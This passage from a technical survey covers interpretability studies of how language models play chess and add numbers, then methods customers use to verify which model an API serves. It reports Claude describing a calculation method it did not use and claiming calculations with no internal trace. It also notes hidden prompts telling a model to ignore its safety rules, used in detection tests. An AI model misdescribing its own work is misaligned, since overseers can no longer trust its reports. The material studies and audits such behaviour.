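A probe can find information that the model never uses. Karvonen therefore changed the model's internal board to see whether its moves changed too. The first step was to find a piece the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. The probe's weights for "my pawn on c2" define a direction in the activations. Karvonen subtracted some of that direction while the model was running but left the list of moves unchanged, so the pawn was still on c2 according to the text.

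Karvonen repeated this in 5,000 positions. After the edit, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on a board without the deleted piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, mostly because the model moved that piece. The method was somewhat crude, since deleting one pawn also made the others less distinct. Still, the edit would not have changed the moves of an outside engine that received only the move list.

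The model also estimated how good the players were. A probe on its activations could tell players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the untrained network. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model won 16.7% against Stockfish's lowest level. Pushing its activations towards "high skill" raised that to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random opening had led the model to predict the moves of weak players. Carlini had offered the same explanation for why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved fewer puzzles after a silly sequence of moves, and Karvonen's result makes that explanation more plausible.

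General-purpose models seem to represent chess positions too. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) describes 737 linear probes trained on Qwen and Mistral models that the researchers had not trained further on chess. The researchers conclude that such models learn to represent the game from their normal training.

#### Does the model use the board it has?

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, doubt that these internal boards do much to determine the moves. They trained 24 chess models of 86 million weights each, some of them on Karvonen's game collections. None of the models always followed the rules, though those with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. They then built an opponent that always plays legally but picks the move most likely to provoke an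 illegal reply. It provoked one in just under 40% of games against a model trained on 16 million Lichess games, and in 86% when each side had first made 30 random moves.

Another opponent, which aimed to confuse the board probe, was much less effective. When it did get the Lichess model to make an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe decoded, so the correct information was present in the activations but the model hadn't acted on it.

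This doesn't refute Karvonen's result. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen's larger model represented the board most accurately around layer 12 of 16. A model could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move and keep only traces of it in the last layer. Karvonen's edits to the internal board did change the model's moves. The newer study shows that the internal board is unreliable in unfamiliar games, a weakness an engine would not have.

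### How models add

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models, adds two numbers. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using components that are easier to interpret, which they call features. A feature might respond, for example, whenever the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

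For 36 + 59, researchers found two main paths running in parallel inside the model. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that the answer ends in 5, which it can do because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no sums. In one example, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995. It seems to have calculated the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, rather than recalling it from memory. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

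When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the calculation. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do them by a separate process. So a model can misdescribe its own method even when it has used no tool and there is nothing to conceal.

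Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked for the cosine of a large number, sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. This suggests that Claude didn't do the calculation, but the method captures only a fraction of what the model does, so it could have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt took a few hours of human effort to analyze.

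#### Numbers as clocks

Studies of open models have found a similar division between rough size and exact detail. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with open weights, extra training on addition. They then followed problems such as 15 + 93 through its 48 layers. Around the middle layers, its provisional answer was seldom right but often within 10 of the true sum. Some parts of the network made all numbers near 108 more likely, while others did this for all even numbers or all numbers with the right last digit. When the same network was trained on sums without first learning from ordinary text, it learned only the rough size and was less accurate.

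These patterns are periodic functions, meaning that they repeat at regular intervals, as the hands of a clock do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found them in three open models with about six to eight billion weights each. The models represent a number a partly as a point on a line and partly as positions on several circles. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the position is

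(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)).

Adding b turns the hand further by an angle of 2πb/T, which leaves it at the position for a + b. The main circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59 they would give:

| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest circle would be enough on its own if the model could read it perfectly, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On the smallest circle, they are on opposite sides. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, suggests in its article *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the small circles are there to separate neighbouring numbers.

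Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use these circles. They ran a model on the wrong sum, inserted the values their formula gave for the right number, and measured how far the output moved towards the right answer. It moved almost as far as when they inserted the model's real activations. The formula worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced addition in one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, to 28 neurons in a single layer. Neurons here are the units of the layer's feed-forward block, and these 28 are about 0.2% of them. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the block instead left accuracy at 86%.

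The model uses the same neurons for dates. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted total, or exactly 100 more, over 60% of the time.

Two of the 28 neurons help distinguish odd answers from even ones. Without them, the model gave more weight to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or even when it was odd. A similar mechanism might explain why a small Qwen model, when it got a digit wrong in multiplication, nearly always still got right whether the digit was odd or even, although nobody has traced those errors inside that model. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models add in the same way as Llama. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports that caution,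 because it found that models with similar representations of numbers can differ in what they have learned to do with them.

### General skill or memorised patterns?

A skill stored in a model's weights can still be narrow. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, argues that chess-trained language models owe their high test scores largely to pattern-matching. To show this, Tang trained KinGPT, a deliberately limited model with 25 million weights, only on chess positions and the best move in each. The test used 600 positions from 300 puzzles, each with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves.

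| Model | Training | Best move found | Usable legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzle version | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, game version | 54,681 positions from engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, combined version | Both | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base, 3 billion weights | Chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites | 27.9% | 83.7% |

KinGPT's combined version also found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles on twenty themes, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a chess model with 4 billion weights, though the two figures come from different samples of puzzles. Tang argues that if a tiny model with no wider knowledge of chess can beat these larger models, puzzle scores are poor evidence that the larger models understand the game.

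That seems right about the puzzles, but KinGPT's own results are harder to interpret. The game version did terribly, which could mean that the skill doesn't carry over from games to puzzles. But the puzzle version had seen about 240 times as many positions, so the amount of training may matter as much as the kind. Tang removed the test positions from the puzzle version's training data, so it couldn't simply look up the answers and must have learned patterns that apply to new positions of a familiar type. Tang didn't look inside any of the models, so the study can't show what those patterns are.

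Unfamiliar positions give a better idea of how far a skill extends. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model with 270 million weights to choose Stockfish's preferred move. They removed every position of certain kinds from its training data, such as those with three white queens. The model still moved legally at least 96% of the time on most kinds of position it had never seen, and 90.2% of the time on boards full of extra knights and rooks. The quality of its moves suffered more. It chose Stockfish's preferred move in 56.3% of ordinary test positions, about 30% of those with extra pieces such as a third queen, and 2% of the extreme ones. It had apparently learned the rules fairly generally and the strategy less so. Legal play was easier for this model than for Balogh and Jelasity's models because it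 received the position directly, while theirs had to work out the position from the moves.

Large commercial models show the same decline. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* compares 500 well-known opening positions, 500 reached by random moves, and 500 with scattered pieces. With little or no reasoning, the GPT models' play on the scattered boards fell to about the level of random moves, and every model tested made far more illegal moves there. A chess engine would have handled these positions easily, so this is also evidence that those models weren't passing the positions to one.

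Further training can do more than strengthen a model's existing habits. Shen and colleagues rewarded their models for solving puzzles and kept the test positions out of the training data. On easy puzzles, the training mostly reinforced correct moves the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led them to correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

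For the question of hidden tools, general skills and memorised patterns both count as learned ability, because both are in the weights. But the difference matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the model for a new kind of problem.

### From an open model to a closed product

Karvonen's small models prove that a language model can learn to play reasonable chess from move lists alone. This makes it much more plausible that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did the same, but it doesn't show what OpenAI was running. Likewise, Anthropic's work shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds when it does the sum itself, but a product built on the same model could send the sum to a code tool instead.

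Tang's study shows how much an attached tool can change a model's results. RedPajama 3B, a general-purpose open model, found the best move in 1.2% of the 600 positions and gave a usable legal move in 19.3%. Tang then added software that checked whether each move was legal and used Stockfish to check whether it was good enough. If a move failed, the software gave the model feedback on the error and a list of legal alternatives, then let it try again, up to ten times. With this help, the model found the best move in 21.2% of positions and a legal one in 95.3%. Ten tries without it raised the figures to only 2.0% and 50.8%.

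The model's weights were the same throughout. If a company sold the model and Stockfish together under the model's name, a researcher who studied the weights would correctly conclude that the model was hopeless at chess and would find no trace of Stockfish.

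## Can a customer check which model is answering?

A customer can often check whether a service is running the model it names, but only by comparing it with a copy they trust. The usual method is to send both the same prompts and test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. This can detect a quite different model for less than a dollar, but it is much less reliable when the substitute is a compressed copy of the right model or answers only some of the requests. The test may also flag an honest provider that has only added a hidden instruction, and a provider that can recognise the test can pass it every time. Secure hardware can give better evidence, but few services offer it.

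The tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which limits which providers they can expose. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weights model and compare it with a paid service. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, the only reference is the maker's own API, so the tests can expose a dishonest gateway (a third-party service that resells or forwards access to other companies' models) but not a dishonest maker. A customer who suspects OpenAI itself can at most compare its current answers with earlier ones, which can show that something has changed but not which model is answering.

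### What the customer is testing

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named and billed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, express the problem in probabilities, because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the specified model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the service does. An honest provider has

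P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

for every prompt x the customer might send.

A provider can also substitute only some of the answers. If it sends each request to the right model with probability p and otherwise to a cheaper alternative, the customer's answers come from the mixture

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x).

Suppose the right model begins its answer to some question with "Yes" 90% of the time, and the alternative does so 70% of the time. If a tenth of the requests go to the alternative, the customer gets "Yes" 88% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7). The customer would have to ask that question thousands of times to tell 88% from 90% reliably.

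The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, another company's model, or a version with extra training. It may also be a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. Quantization saves memory and money and usually changes the answers very little, so a quantized copy is the hardest substitute to detect.

A test can raise a false alarm about an honest provider or miss a real substitution. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a real substitution. Most of the tests below have a target false-alarm rate of 5%, so one with 5% power is no more likely to flag a dishonest provider than an honest one.

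### Simple checks

Asking a model for its name reveals little. Cai and colleagues asked four open models and their compressed copies such questions 500 times each. The replies gave the family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but not the model's size or whether it was compressed. When asked directly for those details, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also put a false name in the system prompt. When the researchers told models from three other developers that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models gave their real names much less often. Some still contradicted the prompt, for example by replying that Mistral AI had trained them.

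Writing style is more informative. A text classifier is a small model trained to recognise which of several models wrote a passage by its habits of wording, or fingerprint. In earlier research, classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%. But when Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to separate original models from their compressed copies, using 10,000 training texts from each version, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

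Exam scores have the same weakness. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%. A high temperature setting that the provider hasn't disclosed can also lower a score.

Checking that a service returns exactly the same text as a local copy of the model is an unreliable test, even when the customer sets the temperature to zero so that the model always picks its most likely token. In 100 prompts sent to several services, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match. Graphics chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, providers use different software, and one changed token affects everything after it.

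### Comparing two collections of answers

Model equality testing avoids the need for exact matches by comparing whole collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a service and a trusted copy and measured the distance between the two collections. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)].

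Here a and a′ are two answers from the service, b and b′ are two from the trusted copy, and E is the average over many such pairs, each answering the same prompt. The function k measures how similar two answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions where both have the same token.

Suppose two answers from the service agree at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the trusted copy, but an answer from the service agrees with one from the trusted copy at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the same model produced both sets of answers, the three averages should be about equal and the discrepancy close to zero.

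Even when both collections of answers come from the same source, the discrepancy will seldom be exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value is suspicious. A permutation test answers this by mixing all the answers together, dividing them at random into two new collections, and calculating the discrepancy again. The tester repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If twelve of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 1.2%. The tester concludes that the two sources differ if the p-value is below 5%.

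An audit with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each cost less than a dollar. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% against compressed copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as coming from a particular service. Swaps among 13 different models were easier to detect. Power was 100% for every swap except some within the Llama family, such as Llama 3.1 8B for the 70B version, where it fell to about 75%.

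The test failed in some cases despite the median result. When Cai and colleagues tried it on 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even if the copy wrote every answer. It did better with larger models, but if the copy wrote only a fifth of the answers, its power fell to about 5%, no better than chance.

### Ranking one answer at a time

Sending the same prompt ten times also looks suspicious. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once and uses ordinary questions from real conversations. The trusted copy, running on the tester's own computer, answers each prompt 100 times.

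The tester then scores all the answers by how unusual their wording is to the trusted copy. At each point in an answer, the copy can list every possible next token in order of probability. A token at the top of the list has rank 1, and an unlikely one may have a rank in the thousands. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The tester finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

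r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the local answers and ties with none, r is 0.73.

If the service runs the named model, its answer is another draw from the same source, so over many prompts the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a substitute keeps choosing words to which the named model assigns low probability, the values of r cluster near 1.

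The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread. With n prompts and the values of r sorted from lowest to highest, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

For four prompts, evenly spaced values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give about 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. A real test uses around 100 prompts.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power, or its chance of detecting a substitution, over shares of substituted answers from none to all. The average was 39%, 59% and 64% for 4-bit copies of three models, but only about 5% for 8-bit copies of two of them, which the test could not detect. A test based on the maximum mean discrepancy averaged 21%, 50% and 63% on the 4-bit copies.

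### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the text along with the probability that the model gave each token. A customer with a trusted copy of the model can run the same text through it and compare the probabilities. This check is much more sensitive than comparing the text, because two models that write the same sentence will usually have given its tokens different probabilities. Cai and colleagues judged it the strongest method that relies on software alone.

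Even with the right model, the numbers don't match perfectly. They varied between two types of Nvidia chip and between different programs for running models, especially in the first few tokens. Processing many customers' requests together may introduce further differences.

The larger problem is access to the token probabilities and model weights that the method needs. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold these numbers, because researchers had used detailed probabilities to work out facts about the design of closed models. Several large providers then restricted the features that made this possible. The method also can't check a gateway that sells a closed model, because that model's weights aren't available.

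### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

A closed model can be identified by its answers to moderately obscure factual questions. Nearly every model can correctly say when the Second World War ended, and hardly any could give a consistent answer about the height of an obscure church tower. The useful questions are between these extremes, where a model gives the same answer every time but other models give different ones. The answer can be wrong, because a mistake that a model repeats reliably identifies it just as well.

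In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test from such facts. They asked the official version of a model to propose names and numbers on some theme, turned these into short questions, and asked each question again with different wording and settings. They kept only the questions that the model always answered the same way. When they later asked four models such questions, each repeated its earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

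The test allows for some variation in the official service's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own stored answers on three of 224 questions (1.3%). The true rate could be higher, so the test uses the 99% upper confidence bound, about 4.4%. It then calculates the probability that an honest service would disagree with the stored answers at least as often as the suspect does, treating each question as an independent trial at that rate. With 224 valid answers, a suspect would fail if it disagreed on 16 or more.

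Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial models and detected all 155 substitutions that would make economic sense because the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. None of the 16 comparisons of a model with itself raised a false alarm. Sixteen trials can't establish that false alarms are very rare, because a test with a 17% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. Another 28 trials on an expanded group of models in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, which makes the result more convincing. Once the questions were ready, one audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

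### Detecting occasional substitution

How many queries a test needs depends on how often the provider cheats. Suppose it substitutes 10% of the answers, at random, and the customer could recognise a substituted answer with certainty. Each query misses the cheating with probability 0.9, so ten queries all miss it with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If a provider substitutes 10% of answers, a customer who stops after ten queries has a 35% chance of finding no substituted answers. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the customer needs 29 queries, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.9²⁸ is just over it. If the provider substitutes 1% of answers, the customer needs 299.

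No single answer proves which model is replying, because any model sometimes writes something out of character. A tester has to show that odd answers come up too often for the named model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, October 2026) describes a way to do this for open models. The tester sends about 200 ordinary prompts, once each, and runs the replies through a trusted copy of the named model.

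For each token, the copy gives a surprisal s, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability and is therefore large for unlikely tokens. The copy's probabilities also determine the average surprisal H to expect at that point and its variance σ². The score of a whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

An answer written by the named model should score zero, give or take about one. A score above 3 means the answer contains far more surprising words than that model would normally produce.

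Before counting the high scores, the tester adjusts for the service's temperature, which may differ from what the customer requested. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat more surprising, while occasional substitution makes a few of them very surprising. The tester therefore calculates the scores at a range of temperatures and chooses the temperature at which the scores add up closest to zero. This removes most of the general shift and leaves the outliers. To set a limit on outliers, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the right model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. For each setting, they found the number of outliers that an honest service would exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest number as the limit. In one set of tests, the limit was seven outliers among 200 answers.

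On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, with a median of 99%. The failures involved the previous release of the same model. When one version of Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B in long answers, the audit missed it at least 93% of the time, regardless of how many queries the testers sent or what share of the answers came from the substitute. Each audit cost under $0.16 in API charges and required two to eight minutes of computing on a powerful graphics chip.

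The knowledge test can also detect partial substitution, but only when more requests are substituted. Fang and colleagues simulated two rounds of questions and reached 95% power when a cheap substitute handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes in the same price class, the range was 22% to 55%.

A customer may get the right model but less reasoning than they paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) describes a way to test for this without a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends the same problem as a paid high-effort request and as a control, then compares the two answers. If the service ignores the effort setting, swapping the answers should make no statistical difference. The tester assumes the service is cheating until the evidence shows otherwise. The test could certify 20 of 27 models from 11 providers, in the best case after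 14 requests, so if it fails to certify a model, that may mean only that the test doesn't work well for that model.

### When an honest provider fails the test

Under the formal definition, any difference in the answers counts as substitution, but a provider can alter the answers without changing the model's weights, for example by using a different temperature, discouraging repeated words, or adding a system prompt. In an audit of Mistral 7B on a Hugging Face service, a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy raised an alarm every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

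Two groups measured how often changes of this kind cause false alarms. Both used the correct weights throughout, so any alarm was false. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*AgentProv*, 2026) gave five models different system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", or about fifty tokens of customer-service instructions. Fang and colleagues changed the role, temperature and background documents for five other models.

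| Test | False alarms in Wang and colleagues' trials | False alarms in Fang and colleagues' trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 10 of 15 | 29 of 30 |
| Rank test | 8 of 15 | Not included |
| LLMmap, which identifies a model from its replies to set questions | 3 of 15 | 19 of 30 |
| IRIS, which uses biases in a model's "random" choices | Not included | 6 of 30 |
| AgentProv | 1 of 15 | Not included |
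| KBF, the knowledge test | Not included | 0 of 30 |

Each group found that its own test did best, so the results call for some caution. The inventors of IRIS report better results than Fang and colleagues found. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a small change in temperature triggered an alarm 8% of the time, and switching to a different model triggered one 78% of the time. But both groups agree that model equality testing reacts to harmless changes. A system prompt of a single space triggered it for three of the five models.

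AgentProv tries to avoid the problem by recording which tools the model chooses instead of what it writes. The tester offers several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars with different names, and makes a neutral request like scheduling a meeting. Models have stable preferences among such tools, presumably from their training, and a sentence about customer service seldom changes them. The full test runs 20 situations 50 times each and compares how often the service and the trusted copy choose each tool. It told the two models apart in all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models.

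Wang and colleagues then used the gateway OpenRouter to run three tests on nine services that each claimed to run a particular open model. They also compared the number of input tokens each service reported with the number they had sent. Extra tokens suggest that the provider added a hidden prompt.

| Claimed model | Extra tokens | Model equality testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
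| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 7 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Llama 3.2 1B | About 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Qwen3 14B | About 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Llama 3 8B | About 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None found | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Qwen3 8B | None found | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gemma 3 4B | None found | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mistral Nemo | None found | Fail | Fail | Fail |

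Of the nine services, model equality testing passed one, the rank test passed two and AgentProv passed seven. The tests agreed on only two services, which failed all three. Nobody outside the providers knows what the nine were running, so the results can't show which test was right. Hidden prompts could explain why the two text-based tests failed most of the first five services, but they don't explain why Qwen3 8B failed both, since it showed no sign of a hidden prompt. Mistral Nemo is the best candidate for further investigation because it failed all three tests and the token count gives no innocent explanation.

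Whether an alarm about a hidden prompt is false depends on what the customer wants to know. Zhu and colleagues also tested their method on prompts that secretly told a model to ignore its safety rules, and counted each detection as a success. The same sensitivity to hidden prompts caused the false alarms in Wang and colleagues' trials. A customer who wants the model exactly as its developer released it could reasonably object to either kind of prompt, but neither is evidence that the provider swapped the model.

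Making a test more tolerant can also make it miss real substitution. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the two older tests to accept all the legitimate settings on their list, false alarms on honest services almost disappeared, but so did the tests' ability to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. API-TAIL's results depend on the list being complete. When they left out settings that discourage repetition, its false-alarm rate on the service run by Qwen's developer rose from 3.5% to 27%. It also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones.

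False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 services substitute models and a test catches 95 of them. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 7%, it also flags 63 of the 900 honest services, so 60% of the flagged services are substituting models. If the rate is 67%, it flags 603 honest services, and the share falls to 14%. A single failed test is therefore a good reason to question the provider or run a different kind of test, but a poor basis for a public accusation.

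### When the provider recognises the test

All of these tests assume that the provider treats test prompts like any others. A provider that can recognise them can send them to the right model and everything else to a cheap one:

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) if x is a test prompt, and P_alt(y|x) otherwise.

The tester then receives exactly what an honest provider would have sent, so the test flags this provider no more often than it wrongly flags an honest one. More queries or better statistics make no difference, because no calculation can distinguish two cases that produce the same data.

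A provider can easily recognise some tests, because their questions have been published or because few ordinary customers send the same prompt ten times or ask a model who made it. It could then give better service to new accounts, or to accounts belonging to known researchers, even without recognising a test. A provider can also prepare answers in advance. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, and it passed AgentProv in situations it had been trained on but failed in new ones.

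Testers can make it harder for a provider to recognise a test by using fresh, private questions that resemble normal requests. KBF and AgentProv allow for new questions, and the rank test and API-TAIL work with ordinary prompts. Because API-TAIL needs only prompts and their answers, a customer could apply it to answers already received in normal work. There would then be no test questions for the provider to recognise, but the customer would need enough answers and a copy of the model.

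A provider can also evade detection by using a cheaper model for only some answers, chosen at random, though this saves less money. With AgentProv, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o once half of the answers were genuine. For GPT-5.4 and its mini version, 40% genuine answers were enough to hide the substitution. A provider could therefore replace about half of its answers and still pass that test, so a customer worried about partial substitution would do better with a test designed to detect it.

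### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation gives the customer a signed statement from secure hardware about which software it is running, so the customer doesn't have to guess from the answers. The hardware is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a processor that the owner's other software can't read or alter. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attestation works. When a program starts in the enclave, the hardware calculates a short code, called a measurement, from the entire program. Changing even one character of the program would change the measurement. The customer sends a random number, and the hardware returns a document that contains this number, the measurement and the key for the current connection. The hardware signs the document with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.

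The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old document, and the connection key shows that the customer is connected to that enclave. The customer sends the prompt only after these checks pass.

The program and the model are usually separate files, so a measurement of the program alone doesn't identify the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that connects the two by including the expected digests of the weights and other model files in the measured software. A digest is a short code calculated in the same way as the measurement. Before loading the model, the software calculates the digests of the files it has received and stops if they differ from the expected ones. It also checks that the graphics chips are genuine and in secure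 mode, so users don't have to.

Attestation slows a model only slightly. Cai and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the secure mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, the secure mode reduced output by 2.9% in tokens per second and delayed the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%, but a commercial service normally handles many at once. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-weight one.

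#### What it leaves unproved

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the measured software contained a router that sent half of the requests to a cheap model, the hardware would still sign a valid statement about it. Customers can rule this out only if someone they trust has read the source code and confirmed that it produces the attested measurement. Attestation could then expose any hidden routing, including calls to a calculator or a chess engine, which the statistical tests above aren't designed to find.

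A customer can download an open model and calculate its digest, but for a closed model the customer has only the number the company publishes. That number can show that today's weights are the same as last month's, or that a gateway is running the file its maker released, but not that the weights are as capable as the company's advertising suggests.

Customers must also trust the hardware. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip maker, its secret keys and its internal software. Xie and colleagues note that attackers who have physical access, or who can measure side effects such as timing, may be able to extract an enclave's secrets. A provider that wanted to deceive its customers would have physical access, because it owns the building where the chips are.

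Attesting a gateway proves less than attesting the model. Xie and colleagues built a gateway whose enclave passes requests and replies on unchanged. It uses 851 lines of trusted code and adds about six milliseconds per request. It stops the gateway's owner from reading or rewriting messages or sending them to an unapproved destination. But customers must still trust the model provider to be honest, and the gateway can't show which model the provider ran.

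The provider could instead sign each reply. *AEX* (2026) distinguishes signatures, which show which parts of a message the signer approved, from attestation, which shows which measured software is running, and statistical tests, which show which model the answers resemble. A signature would help prove that a gateway had altered a reply, but it would not help against a dishonest provider, who could sign a false model name.

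#### Who offers it

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists several smaller services that run models in enclaves in production (NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes), and lists Microsoft's Azure as offering a preview. The main purpose is to prevent the provider from reading customers' prompts, so a customer who wants to check the model needs to find out whether a service's attestation covers the weights as well as the software.

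The largest companies had not followed by September 2026. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented such a service. Google and Amazon rent out secure machines but did not offer attested answers through Vertex AI or Bedrock, their main AI services for developers. *Beyond Training* considers the hardware ready and suggests that companies could comply if a regulator required attestation within two or three years.

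### Proof by mathematics

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that those weights produced the answer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer learns only that the calculation was correct, so the weights stay secret.

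Proving which model gave an answer is difficult because it takes so much computing. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, after 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, zkLLM would need about 23 days to prepare and 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens.

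Checking only part of the calculation takes far less computing time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a full record of the calculation and then reveals a few paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The customer receives about 3.4 megabytes per proof, including some of the model's weights, which the maker of a closed model might not want to reveal.

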